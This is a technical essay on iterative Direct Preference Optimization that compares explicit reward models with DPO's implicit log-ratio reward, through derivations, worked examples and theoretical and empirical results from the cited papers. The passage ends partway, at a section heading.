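# Should Iterative Direct Preference Optimization Keep an Explicit Reward Model?

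## How iterative DPO works and where a reward model can enter

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text and been through supervised fine-tuning on example answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented DPO, which uses no separate reward model, as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a reward model to score answers, then trains the language model to earn high scores.

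Iterative DPO, which appeared later the same year, runs the method in rounds. In each round, the model writes new answers, something ranks them, and the model trains on the ranked pairs. Some researchers think the reward model should return to do the ranking, while others prefer a score computed from the DPO-trained model's own probabilities.

### From preference pairs to an explicit reward model

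A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, one chosen ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$). In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the fine-tuned model writes both responses and a person picks the better one. Developers collect comparisons instead of absolute ratings because human raters often struggle to give accurate ratings and find it easier to choose between two options, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Workflow*.

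A choice shows which response won and leaves open by how much. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, fills the gap. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the scores fix the probability of each choice:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

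Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference between the scores affects these probabilities, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing, and DPO depends on this. The model is a simplification. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call it unreasonable for data that pools many raters, while Dong and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation. The usual training losses for explicit and implicit rewards both assume it, so the flaw does not by itself favour either.

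To build an explicit reward model, developers usually take the fine-tuned language model, remove the last layer (the one that outputs probabilities for the next token) and put in its place a linear layer that outputs a single number. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the result as $r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$. Here $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden representation, the vector that the network computes after reading the prompt and the response, and $u$ is a vector of learned weights. Training minimizes

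$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is logistic regression on score differences. The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's, and pairs in which the chosen response already scores much higher contribute little.

### From the reward to DPO

In RLHF the finished reward model becomes the target of a second training stage. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, which is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Write $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model, a fixed model that is usually a copy of the policy from before the stage began. The stage looks for the policy that solves

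$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ controls how strongly divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues include this penalty because the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and because a policy without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. This stage usually relied on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Dong and colleagues point out that PPO keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, a value network, the reward model and the reference.

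DPO solves the same problem with algebra. Lambert gives the full derivation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and it can be summarized in four steps.

1. The reward and the KL term both average over the policy's own responses, so they fit under one expectation. Flipping the sign and dividing by $\beta$ turns the maximization into

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

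2. Now define a new distribution, with a normalizing constant $Z(x)$ that makes its probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

For each prompt, the expression from step 1 equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, obtained by multiplying each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1.

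3. The sum in $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it exactly for a real language model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

4. Put this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels. What is left contains only probabilities that the two language models can supply. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy turns the surviving part of the reward into the implicit reward:

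$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Maximizing the likelihood of the observed choices then gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Set beside $\mathcal{L}_R$, this is the same loss with the implicit reward where the score of the explicit model used to stand.

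DPO thus trains a policy and a reward model in the same weights. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reward modelling does not disappear under DPO, and Lambert remarks that people often misunderstand this.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the new form loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same best policy. Under mild assumptions, every family of such equivalent rewards has a member that a log-ratio can express. The dispute over iterative DPO is about what a network learns from a limited number of pairs, which the theorem does not address.

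Each DPO update pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, which is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate. But the loss controls only the gap between the two responses, and Lambert describes how both probabilities can fall during training, with the rejected one falling further.

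### A worked example

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and two responses to one prompt have the following log-probabilities, each summed over the response's tokens.

| | Response A | Response B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability under the policy | −40 | −35 |
| Log-probability under the reference | −42 | −34 |
| Difference | +2 | −1 |
| Implicit reward (difference × 0.1) | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The gap in reward is 0.3, and $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.57$, so the implicit reward model gives A a probability of about 57% of being preferred to B. Yet the policy is still $e^5$, or about 150, times as likely to write B as A. Under the reference model, the factor was $e^8$, or about 3,000. Training has raised A's probability relative to B's, and the implicit reward measures that change, not how likely the policy is to write each response.

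The value of $\beta$ affects how confident the preference is, but not its direction. At $\beta = 0.01$ the model would still favour A, with a probability of barely 51%. If a labeller only has to pick the best and worst of several responses, $\beta$ doesn't affect its choices unless the developer adds another term to the score, such as a length penalty.

### The loop

The original form of DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. The responses in them come from the starting model or from other models, and they resemble the policy's own outputs less and less as training goes on. The policy can drift very far from the starting model. Dong and colleagues cite an RLHF run at Anthropic in which the average ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and under the starting model exceeded $e^{25}$. According to Lambert, one of the main explanations researchers offer for DPO's lower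 ceiling compared with online methods is that it relies on other models' responses. The remedy is on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the current policy or a recent version of it.

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed iterative DPO under that name in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 instructions with human preferences. The trained model then wrote four responses to each of 20,000 further prompts, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst responses for each prompt became a new pair. A second round of training used the old and new pairs together. Language models judged the results against an older OpenAI model, and the win rate rose from 50.2% after one round of DPO to 53.6% after two.

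Most later versions follow the same basic procedure, which starts from a policy that has usually been trained with one round of DPO on the original preference pairs.

1. For each prompt in a set, sample $K$ responses from the current policy.
2. Give each response a score. *This is the step in dispute.*
3. Keep the response with the highest score as the chosen one and the response with the lowest as the rejected one. Discard the rest.
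4. Run DPO on the new pairs.
5. Make the newly trained policy the reference model, and return to step 1.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of this loop in which only one line depends on whether the reward model is explicit. On that line, the user obtains the reward either by training an explicit model or by taking the log-ratio from the DPO policy.

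The other steps vary between projects, which matters when comparing results. Dong and colleagues sample half the responses at a higher temperature, which makes the output more random, and half at a lower one to get more varied candidates. They keep the best and worst of eight responses because a wide contrast makes exploration more efficient, and they drop the pair if the two are identical.

Papers handle step 5 differently. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to explain the internal features of other models, follows the skeleton and uses the model from the first DPO round as the reference in the second. Dong and colleagues instead keep the original fine-tuned model as the reference throughout and add each round's pairs to a pool. With a fixed reference, $\beta$ restrains the total distance from the starting model, but if the reference is reset each round, $\beta$ restrains only that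 round's step, and the total distance can keep growing.

Right after the reset, the policy and the reference are the same model, so every log-ratio is zero and the implicit reward ranks all responses equally. Labelling with the implicit reward therefore requires an older reference. In each round, *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scores responses by the log-ratio between the latest policy and the one before it.

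### What can do the ranking

The explicit reward model and the implicit reward are two entries on a longer list of labellers.

- People. Dong and colleagues call a representative group of human labellers the ideal source, and an unaffordable one for most open-source projects.
- An explicit reward model. It scores one response at a time, so the work grows in step with $K$.
- A pairwise preference model, which reads two responses together and outputs the probability that the first is better. Dong and colleagues trained one alongside a scalar reward model. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test set for reward models, it ranked 94.7% of pairs correctly, against 86.4% for the scalar model. They still used the scalar model in their loop, partly because ranking many responses by pairs is far more complicated.
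- A language model with a prompt that asks for a verdict. In the work of Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, this judge is the policy itself. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes an extension called Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also judges its own verdicts, so that the judge improves along with the answers.
- The implicit reward of the policy or of an earlier DPO model.
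- The policy's plain log-probability, with no reference model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) builds its theory of self-rewarding training on this score. In the worked example it would choose B, where the implicit reward chooses A.
- An automatic check. In a second task, Xu and colleagues trained a model to stop repeating itself. A response from ordinary decoding went into a pair as the rejected one if it contained a repeated run of three words, and a response with repetition blocked was the chosen one. No learned reward took part.

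Where human labels or automatic checks are available, there is no need to choose between explicit and implicit rewards. The dispute is about open-ended tasks, where no rule can determine which answer is better and new human labels cost too much.

### Three properties in one phrase

"Keeping an explicit reward model" combines three properties, and a developer can have any one of them without the others.

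The first property is the form of the reward, which is either a linear layer on top of the hidden representation or a log-ratio of probabilities. Razin and colleagues isolate this property most cleanly, by comparing two reward models that share the same initial language model, preference pairs and loss, and differ only in how they compute the score. Swamy and colleagues similarly start both kinds of reward model from one fine-tuned checkpoint and add a single linear layer for the explicit kind.

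Labellers also differ in whether they are separate from the policy. A separate labeller can stay frozen while the policy changes, which keeps the policy's new errors from spreading to it. Explicit reward models are normally separate, but an implicit reward can be too. Lin and colleagues obtain both of their rewards once, before the first round, so their implicit labeller is a fixed snapshot of the first DPO policy. Chen and colleagues use the policy itself as the labeller, so their labeller changes every round.

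The last is preference data that the policy was not trained on. An explicit reward model can learn from any collection of preference pairs, and many projects take advantage of this. Dong and colleagues trained theirs on a broad mixture of open datasets, starting from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, whereas their policy started from the base model and received only supervised fine-tuning. Their labels could therefore carry information from two sources that were not part of the policy's training. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, expect iterative training to have an advantage when the reward model has a large external corpus. They find it puzzling that an advantage also appears when iterative and offline training use the same data.

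| Work | Form of the reward | Labeller during the rounds | Extra preference data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Razin and colleagues | Linear layer and log-ratio compared | No rounds: a test of the reward models alone | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Linear layer and log-ratio compared | Frozen in both cases | No |
| Dong and colleagues | Linear layer | Frozen, separate from the policy | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Log-ratio | The policy itself, updated each round | No |

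A difference in results between the last two pipelines could come from any of the three properties. Evidence suggests that the third can matter a great deal. Dong and colleagues reran their loop with UltraRM-13B, another explicit reward model with a different base model and narrower training data. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, was 20.7% instead of 31.3%. Both labellers were explicit and separate from the policy, so the first two properties cannot explain the gap.

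### The two positions

Supporters of an explicit reward model hold that a network trained only to score responses will rank unfamiliar ones better than a network whose scores are derived from its probabilities. Dong and colleagues conjectured that a discriminator usually generalizes better than a generator. Lin and colleagues concluded from accuracy tests that iterative DPO should include an explicit reward model. Most recently, Zhang and colleagues identified the explicit model as a key factor in iterative DPO's advantage over the one-pass version, though they grant that training on the policy's own responses probably also contributes.

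The opposing view is that a DPO-trained model already contains a reward model, so the loop may as well use it. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues asked whether a DPO policy could label its own responses to new prompts. Chen and colleagues built a pipeline that does so without outside feedback. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) adds that the implicit reward stays aligned with the policy throughout training, whereas an explicit model needs its own training phase and suffers from distribution shift, a mismatch between its training data and the data it judges. Yuan and colleagues similarly object that a frozen reward model cannot improve while the policy does.

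Both camps appeal to distribution shift. A frozen explicit model has to score responses that look less and less like its training data. An implicit reward is updated with the policy every round, but without new human judgments, so there is no guarantee that it ranks the new responses any better than it would have before the update.

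## What theory says about learning a reward model first

A developer with one set of preference pairs can run DPO on them directly, or can first train an explicit reward model on them and use it to label newly sampled responses in iterative DPO. The extra step seems pointless, because no human judges the new responses and the reward model learns about human preferences only from the original pairs.

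Swamy and colleagues state the puzzle with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let $X$ be the true preferences, $Y$ the preference pairs, and $Z$ anything a program computes from $Y$ without consulting $X$ again. Then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The reward model, its labels and the final policy are all examples of $Z$. Both routes also start from the same fine-tuned model, so whatever that model already contains helps both. Yet in controlled training runs, which a later section covers, the detour produced better policies.

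A reward model could still help in two ways that are consistent with the inequality. It could be trained on a larger corpus, since the inequality covers only the case where both routes use the same pairs. It could also help a training run extract more of the available information, which the inequality does not limit. Swamy and colleagues compare this second possibility to a Sudoku puzzle, where extra correct squares add no information because the original ones already determine the solution, but make the puzzle easier to finish. They doubt that the reward model's labels help in this way, because nearly tripling the number of labelled prompts barely changed their results.

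### When both routes reach the same policy

Any policy defines a reward for each complete response, equal to the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Below, $\Pi$ is the set of policies a network can represent, $\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$ is the set of rewards those policies define, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards an explicit model can represent. Swamy and colleagues first prove an equivalence without a reference model, using a bonus for entropy (randomness) instead of the KL penalty. They assume that $\mathcal{R} = \mathcal{R}(\Pi)$, that the loss has a unique minimum, and that training finds it exactly. The proof has three steps.

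1. Fitting the explicit reward and fitting the policy directly minimize the same loss, on the same pairs, over the same set of functions. They therefore find the same function, $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$.
2. The reinforcement learning stage then maximizes the expected value of $\hat r$ plus entropy. This is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from the policy to the distribution proportional to $e^{\hat r}$.
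3. Since $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$, that distribution is $\hat\pi$ itself. It belongs to $\Pi$, so the divergence can reach zero, and reinforcement learning returns the policy that direct fitting had already found.

A companion theorem restores the reference model and shows that RLHF and DPO agree. It also assumes realizability, meaning that the policies that minimize the losses over all possible distributions lie in $\Pi$.

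Both theorems hold even when the preference pairs are few and cover the space of responses poorly. If the data are few and misleading, both methods produce the same bad policy. A shortage of data can therefore explain a gap between the methods only if the two models also learn different functions from those pairs.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs a further condition, that the policy RLHF aims for gives the preferred response the higher probability. Write $\delta$ for the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the other. The optimal policy satisfies

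$$\delta^* = \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

so the condition fails when the reference model leans heavily the wrong way. The worked example in the previous section is such a case if people prefer response A. There $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ was −8, and a reward gap of 0.3 at $\beta = 0.1$ adds only 3, which leaves the policy at −5 and still far likelier to write B.

This objection does not break the equivalence. The formula describes the optimum of both methods, and the DPO derivation uses the difference in reward, which has the right sign whatever the reference model prefers. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum whenever the true reward and the optimal policy lie within their model classes, with no condition on the reference model. Yang and colleagues identify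 a situation in which DPO leaves the policy favouring the worse response, but they grant that RLHF does too, and they propose extra constraints to prevent it. Repeated rounds can also prevent it, as the next calculation shows.

### Repeated rounds in the ideal case

The theorems cover a single pass, but a short calculation extends them to the loop. Take a fixed reward $r$ and reset the reference model to the current policy $\pi_t$ at the start of each round. Assume that:

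- the policy supplies unlimited pairs and gives every response some probability;
- the labeller picks each winner at random, with the Bradley–Terry probability $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$;
- the policy class can represent any distribution, and training finds the exact minimum.

The DPO loss is a cross-entropy between the labeller's probabilities and the probabilities that the implicit reward gives. It reaches its minimum when the two agree on every pair, which means

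$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)} = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$$

for all $y$ and $y'$. So each round multiplies the policy by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales it, and after $t$ rounds

$$\pi_t(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{t\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The implicit reward can also do the labelling after the first round, which uses human pairs whose labels follow $r$. After each round, the latest implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ equals $r$ up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, so the label probabilities in the next round are the same as under $r$. The sequence of policies is therefore the same as with labels from $r$, whether the implicit labeller stays frozen after the first round or changes with the policy.

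A small example shows how strong the effect of repetition is. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The starting policy writes A 20% of the time, and A's reward is higher than B's by 0.1, so people would choose A in only 52.5% of comparisons. At $\beta = 0.1$, each round multiplies the odds that the policy writes A by $e$.

| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
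| Probability of writing A | 20% | 40% | 65% | 83% | 99.98% |

Over repeated rounds, a barely noticeable preference becomes a near-certainty. A single DPO run with $\beta/t$ in place of $\beta$ would also produce $\pi_t$, so adding rounds has the same effect as weakening the penalty for leaving the starting model. If the developer keeps the original reference throughout, as Dong and colleagues do, the policy in the ideal loop stops changing after one round, because $\pi_0 e^{r/\beta}$ already minimizes the loss in every later one. In the case that worries Yang and colleagues, each round that resets the reference adds another 3 to $\delta$, so after three rounds $\delta$ is +1 and the policy prefers A.

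The result depends on the labeller using the log-ratio. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses a loop that also resets the reference every round but uses the policy's plain log-probability as the reward. The same algebra then gives $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$, and human preferences no longer appear in the update. In the two-response example, B's odds would rise from 4 to 1 to about 4 million to 1 after a single round. The paper's theory shows that the effect of an unconfident starting model fades exponentially over the rounds. In the one-round analysis, a policy fails on a prompt if it gives its own most likely response a probability of one half or less. This criterion measures confidence, and the guarantee does not extend to quality as people judge it or to the implicit reward.

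### Hard labels

In the usual loop, the response with the highest score always wins, rather than the winner being drawn at random, so a lead of 0.01 produces the same label as a lead of 5. The target probability for the pair is then 1, which no finite gap in implicit reward can reach. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the final policy depends on when training stops.

If the explicit and implicit rewards agreed exactly, they would give identical hard labels in the next round. But after that round the policy's log-ratio no longer equals $r$, because it also reflects the learning rate, the number of steps and which pairs were sampled. An implicit labeller that changes with the policy carries these effects into its next labels.

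Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) show in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that when each prompt has one pair and one hard label, the minimizers of the DPO loss do not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. In practice policies do stay near the reference, which Hu and colleagues attribute to implicit constraints on training, such as early stopping and weight decay. The KL penalty that motivated the loss therefore does less to keep them there than the derivation suggests.

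Hu and colleagues also object more broadly to rewriting the reward as a log-ratio. They prove that, under mild assumptions, when the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, any loss in a broad family that includes DPO must make the policy worse on the good prompts if it improves the poor ones. The loss depends on the policy only through its ratio to the reference, and with almost any preference data, moving that ratio away from one can lower the loss further. They also show that with probabilistic labels, as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, DPO's optimum puts all its probability on the single best response. Repeated rounds move towards the same result, since $t$ rounds act like one round at $\beta/t$.

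The proposed alternative, EXPO, removes the implicit reward without bringing back an explicit one. One version trains the ratio $\pi(y_1)/(\pi(y_1)+\pi(y_2))$ to match the probability that people prefer $y_1$, and adds a separate penalty for moving away from the reference model. In a toy problem with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 60%, 30% and 10%, EXPO recovered those probabilities when the penalty was very small, while DPO converged on the first response alone. EXPO also had higher win rates than DPO on dialogue data, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4 as judge. Whether 60/30/10 is better than always giving the best answer depends on how much variety a developer wants. None of this shows which labeller is better, because the DPO update is the same whichever model ranks the responses.

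Practice departs from the ideal case in other ways besides hard labels. Swamy and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both trained their reward models for a single pass over the data, which is unlikely to reach an exact minimum. Swamy and colleagues sampled 25 responses per prompt and Zhang and colleagues sampled 8, a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Nobody can check whether a given network can represent the true reward or the best policy.

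### Rewards may be simpler than policies

The assumption $\mathcal{R} = \mathcal{R}(\Pi)$ compares sets of functions. Even when two networks can represent the same functions, some of those functions may be much harder to learn. Swamy and colleagues base their explanation on this difference in difficulty. In many problems, checking a solution is easier than producing one, which they call the generation–verification gap. In their maze example, checking a route only requires seeing whether it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing the right direction at every point.

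A language model faces the maze problem at every token. The best next token depends on all the ways the response could continue, so the quantity behind the policy's token probabilities is

$$Q(s,a) = \log\sum_{\xi\,\text{beginning with}\,(s,a)} \exp\big(r(\xi)\big)$$

where $s$ is the text so far, $a$ the next token and $\xi$ a complete response. An explicit reward model only has to learn $r$. A DPO policy has to learn $Q$, even if the developer will use it for nothing but scoring. Converting $Q$ into token probabilities takes an exponential and a normalization, whereas getting from $r$ to $Q$ means solving a reinforcement learning problem. Shi and colleagues make the same point with the reference model included: the target for each token then mixes the reward with the reference model's own predictions about how the response will continue.

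The hypothesis also assumes that neural network training tends to find simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones require, even in a large network. If the true reward is simple, the explicit model will find it, or something near it, within a small set of simple rewards. The second stage then has to search only the policies that are optimal for some reward in that set, whereas direct DPO searches all of $\Pi$. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the second stage loses nothing, the two-stage route returns the policy in the restricted set that best fits the preference pairs. The reward model narrows the search in a way that would be hard to impose on a policy directly. It adds no information about preferences, so the result is consistent with the data processing inequality.

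They tested the idea on summaries of forum posts. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better, which is expected if the reward is simple. They then looked for tasks where an explicit reward model should lose its advantage. On two-word summaries, which need little planning, labels from an explicit model improved on ordinary DPO by at most about one percentage point. They also replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a score based on word overlap with a human-written summary. To compute this score, a model would need to have the human summaries stored, and it could then copy them out, so checking a summary is as hard as writing one. The explicit model brought no improvement on this task, although a second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room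 to improve.

These results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. Two-word summaries leave few tokens over which an implicit reward can accumulate errors, so any theory that attributes the gap to the sum of log-ratios would predict the same result. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model may have failed to help simply because it learned the strange target badly. The hypothesis also implies that the gap should vanish with enough data. When Swamy and colleagues varied the share of the preference data they used, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. They infer that the full dataset is still far too small, which may be right but leaves the prediction untested. Razin and colleagues dispute the hypothesis itself, arguing that an implicit reward can learn to judge responses without learning to generate them.

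### When a model class cannot fit the truth

Shi and colleagues drop the assumption that the networks can represent the right answer, but still assume unlimited data and exact optimization. They score each final policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
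| Policy class does not | RLHF is at least as good | Equal if the two classes match; otherwise either can win |

One small example produces both unequal cases. A prompt has three responses with true rewards 1, 1 and 0, and the reference model generates each with probability 1/3. The third response's feature vector is the midpoint of the other two.

Suppose first that the policy is the limited model, so its scores must be linear in these features. The score of the third response, the bad one, is then always the average of the other two. People have no preference between the two good responses, so DPO gives them equal scores, and the bad response gets the same score. The policy therefore stays equal to the reference model. Reinforcement learning with the true reward does better by making one of the good responses rare. If the policy writes the first response 95% of the time, it writes the bad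 one about 5% of the time and the other good one almost never. At $\beta = 0.1$, the regularized objective is about 0.86 for this policy and 0.67 for the reference model.

If the policy is unrestricted and the linear limit applies to the reward model instead, the same reasoning shows that the best reward it can fit is equal for all three responses. Reinforcement learning on this constant reward returns the reference model, whereas DPO recovers the optimal policy. If the two were used to label new pairs, the explicit reward model would treat every pair as a tie, while the DPO policy's implicit reward would correctly rank the bad response last.

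The case that favours RLHF is harder to apply to iterative DPO, which has no reinforcement learning stage. Shi and colleagues also analyse an online form of DPO that samples from the current policy. They prove that it cannot close the gap when the policy class is too weak, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring it closer to the RLHF objective. In their analysis, online DPO already receives the true preferences on the new responses. A perfect explicit reward model inside a DPO loop would therefore not help in the three-response example either, since the advantage there comes from the reinforcement learning step.

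Online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the reward and policy classes match and neither contains the truth. It does so by using true preferences on fresh responses, which amounts to collecting new human labels. Neither a learned reward model nor the implicit reward can supply those labels, so the result supports collecting more human judgments rather than dropping the reward model.

Shi and colleagues tested these cases with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, and used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its output layer and last block. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, but lost when only the reward model was weak and when both were. They attribute the loss with both weakened to a particularly poor reward model. They expect weak policies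 to be more common than weak reward models because the policy's function is harder to learn, and they note that developers often get acceptable results from reward models much smaller than the policy.

### Learning from a limited number of pairs

Even when both models can represent the truth, they may need different amounts of data to find it. Shi and colleagues prove this for a task in which a response consists of two tokens, $a$ and $b$. The true reward is

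$$r(a,b) = \beta\,\theta^{\top}\psi(a) + \beta\,e_1^{\top}\psi(a,b)$$

where $\psi$ gives a vector of $d$ features, $e_1$ picks out the first of them, and only $k$ of the $d$ numbers in $\theta$ are nonzero. An explicit reward model can exploit this sparsity. A DPO policy cannot, because its probability for the first token must also account for how the reference model would continue and what reward would follow. That extra term generally involves all the features, so the $k$ numbers that mattered turn into $d$.

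With $n$ preference pairs, the squared error in the reward gaps is at most of order $k\log d/n$ for an explicit reward model if its estimator limits the number of nonzero entries. For DPO, the error is at least of order $d/n$ with any estimator, provided $n$ is at least of order $d^2$.

The size of the advantage depends on how sparse real preferences are. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which between 4.2% and 7.5% of a reward model's parameters were enough. With 4,096 features and 5% of them in use, $k\log d$ is about 1,700, so the bounds differ by a factor of only 2.4 before unknown constants. With ten useful features, the factor would be near 50. The favourable rate also applies to an estimator that is impractical to compute at scale. The practical alternative, which penalizes the sum of the parameters' absolute values, has a bound of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. Where the lower limit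 on DPO's error holds, this bound is no smaller than $d/n$ up to logarithmic factors, so the theorem proves no advantage for the practical estimator. Developers use neither estimator to train reward models. The example establishes that DPO can lose a simple structure in the reward, but not how much this affects a large network. In a test with GPT-2 Large and 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, the explicit reward did have an advantage as the number of pairs fell.

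Zhang and colleagues take a more general approach. They consider a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate preference models that includes the true one, $p^\star$, and choose the candidate $\hat p$ that fits $n$ pairs best. With probability at least $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure),

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_H^2\big(\hat p,\,p^\star\big)\Big] \le \frac{2\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}$$

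where $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A larger set of candidates gives a looser bound, and squaring the number of candidates roughly doubles it.

The bound applies to both explicit and implicit models, so it favours the explicit one only if that model chooses from a smaller set. Zhang and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that it does. First, in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the explicit reward's output layer has about 2,000 parameters, while the layer that produces token probabilities has about 103 million. Second, they trained both kinds of model from the same checkpoint for three epochs on pairs whose winners they had picked by coin flip, so there was no pattern to learn. The implicit model memorized the labels almost perfectly, while the explicit model's training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss from guessing.

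The test shows that the two kinds of model behave differently, which casts doubt on treating them as interchangeable. It is weaker evidence about the size of the two sets. Both models also train the billion or so parameters below the output layer, and a network that large might well memorize the labels with more epochs or a higher learning rate. The test may therefore measure how quickly each model memorizes rather than whether it can. Zhang and colleagues caution that real networks are not finite sets and that the bound mainly describes how error scales. Two upper bounds also cannot establish which error is larger. The bound no longer holds if the smaller set leaves out the true preferences, and in that situation Shi and colleagues find that DPO does better.

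Using an explicit reward model to label noisy data is still risky, even though such a model tends not to memorize noise. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the preference labels in their training runs, iterative DPO with an explicit reward model performed far worse than ordinary DPO, because the loop turned the reward model's unreliable scores into hard labels and trained on them.

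## Why the implicit reward is sensitive to wording

The bounds in the previous section concern how many preference pairs each kind of reward needs. Razin and colleagues ask why two reward models with the same starting network, data and loss rank new responses differently. They conclude that an explicit reward generalizes to new responses through the network's representation of their meaning, whereas the implicit reward depends heavily on which tokens they contain.

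### What one gradient step does

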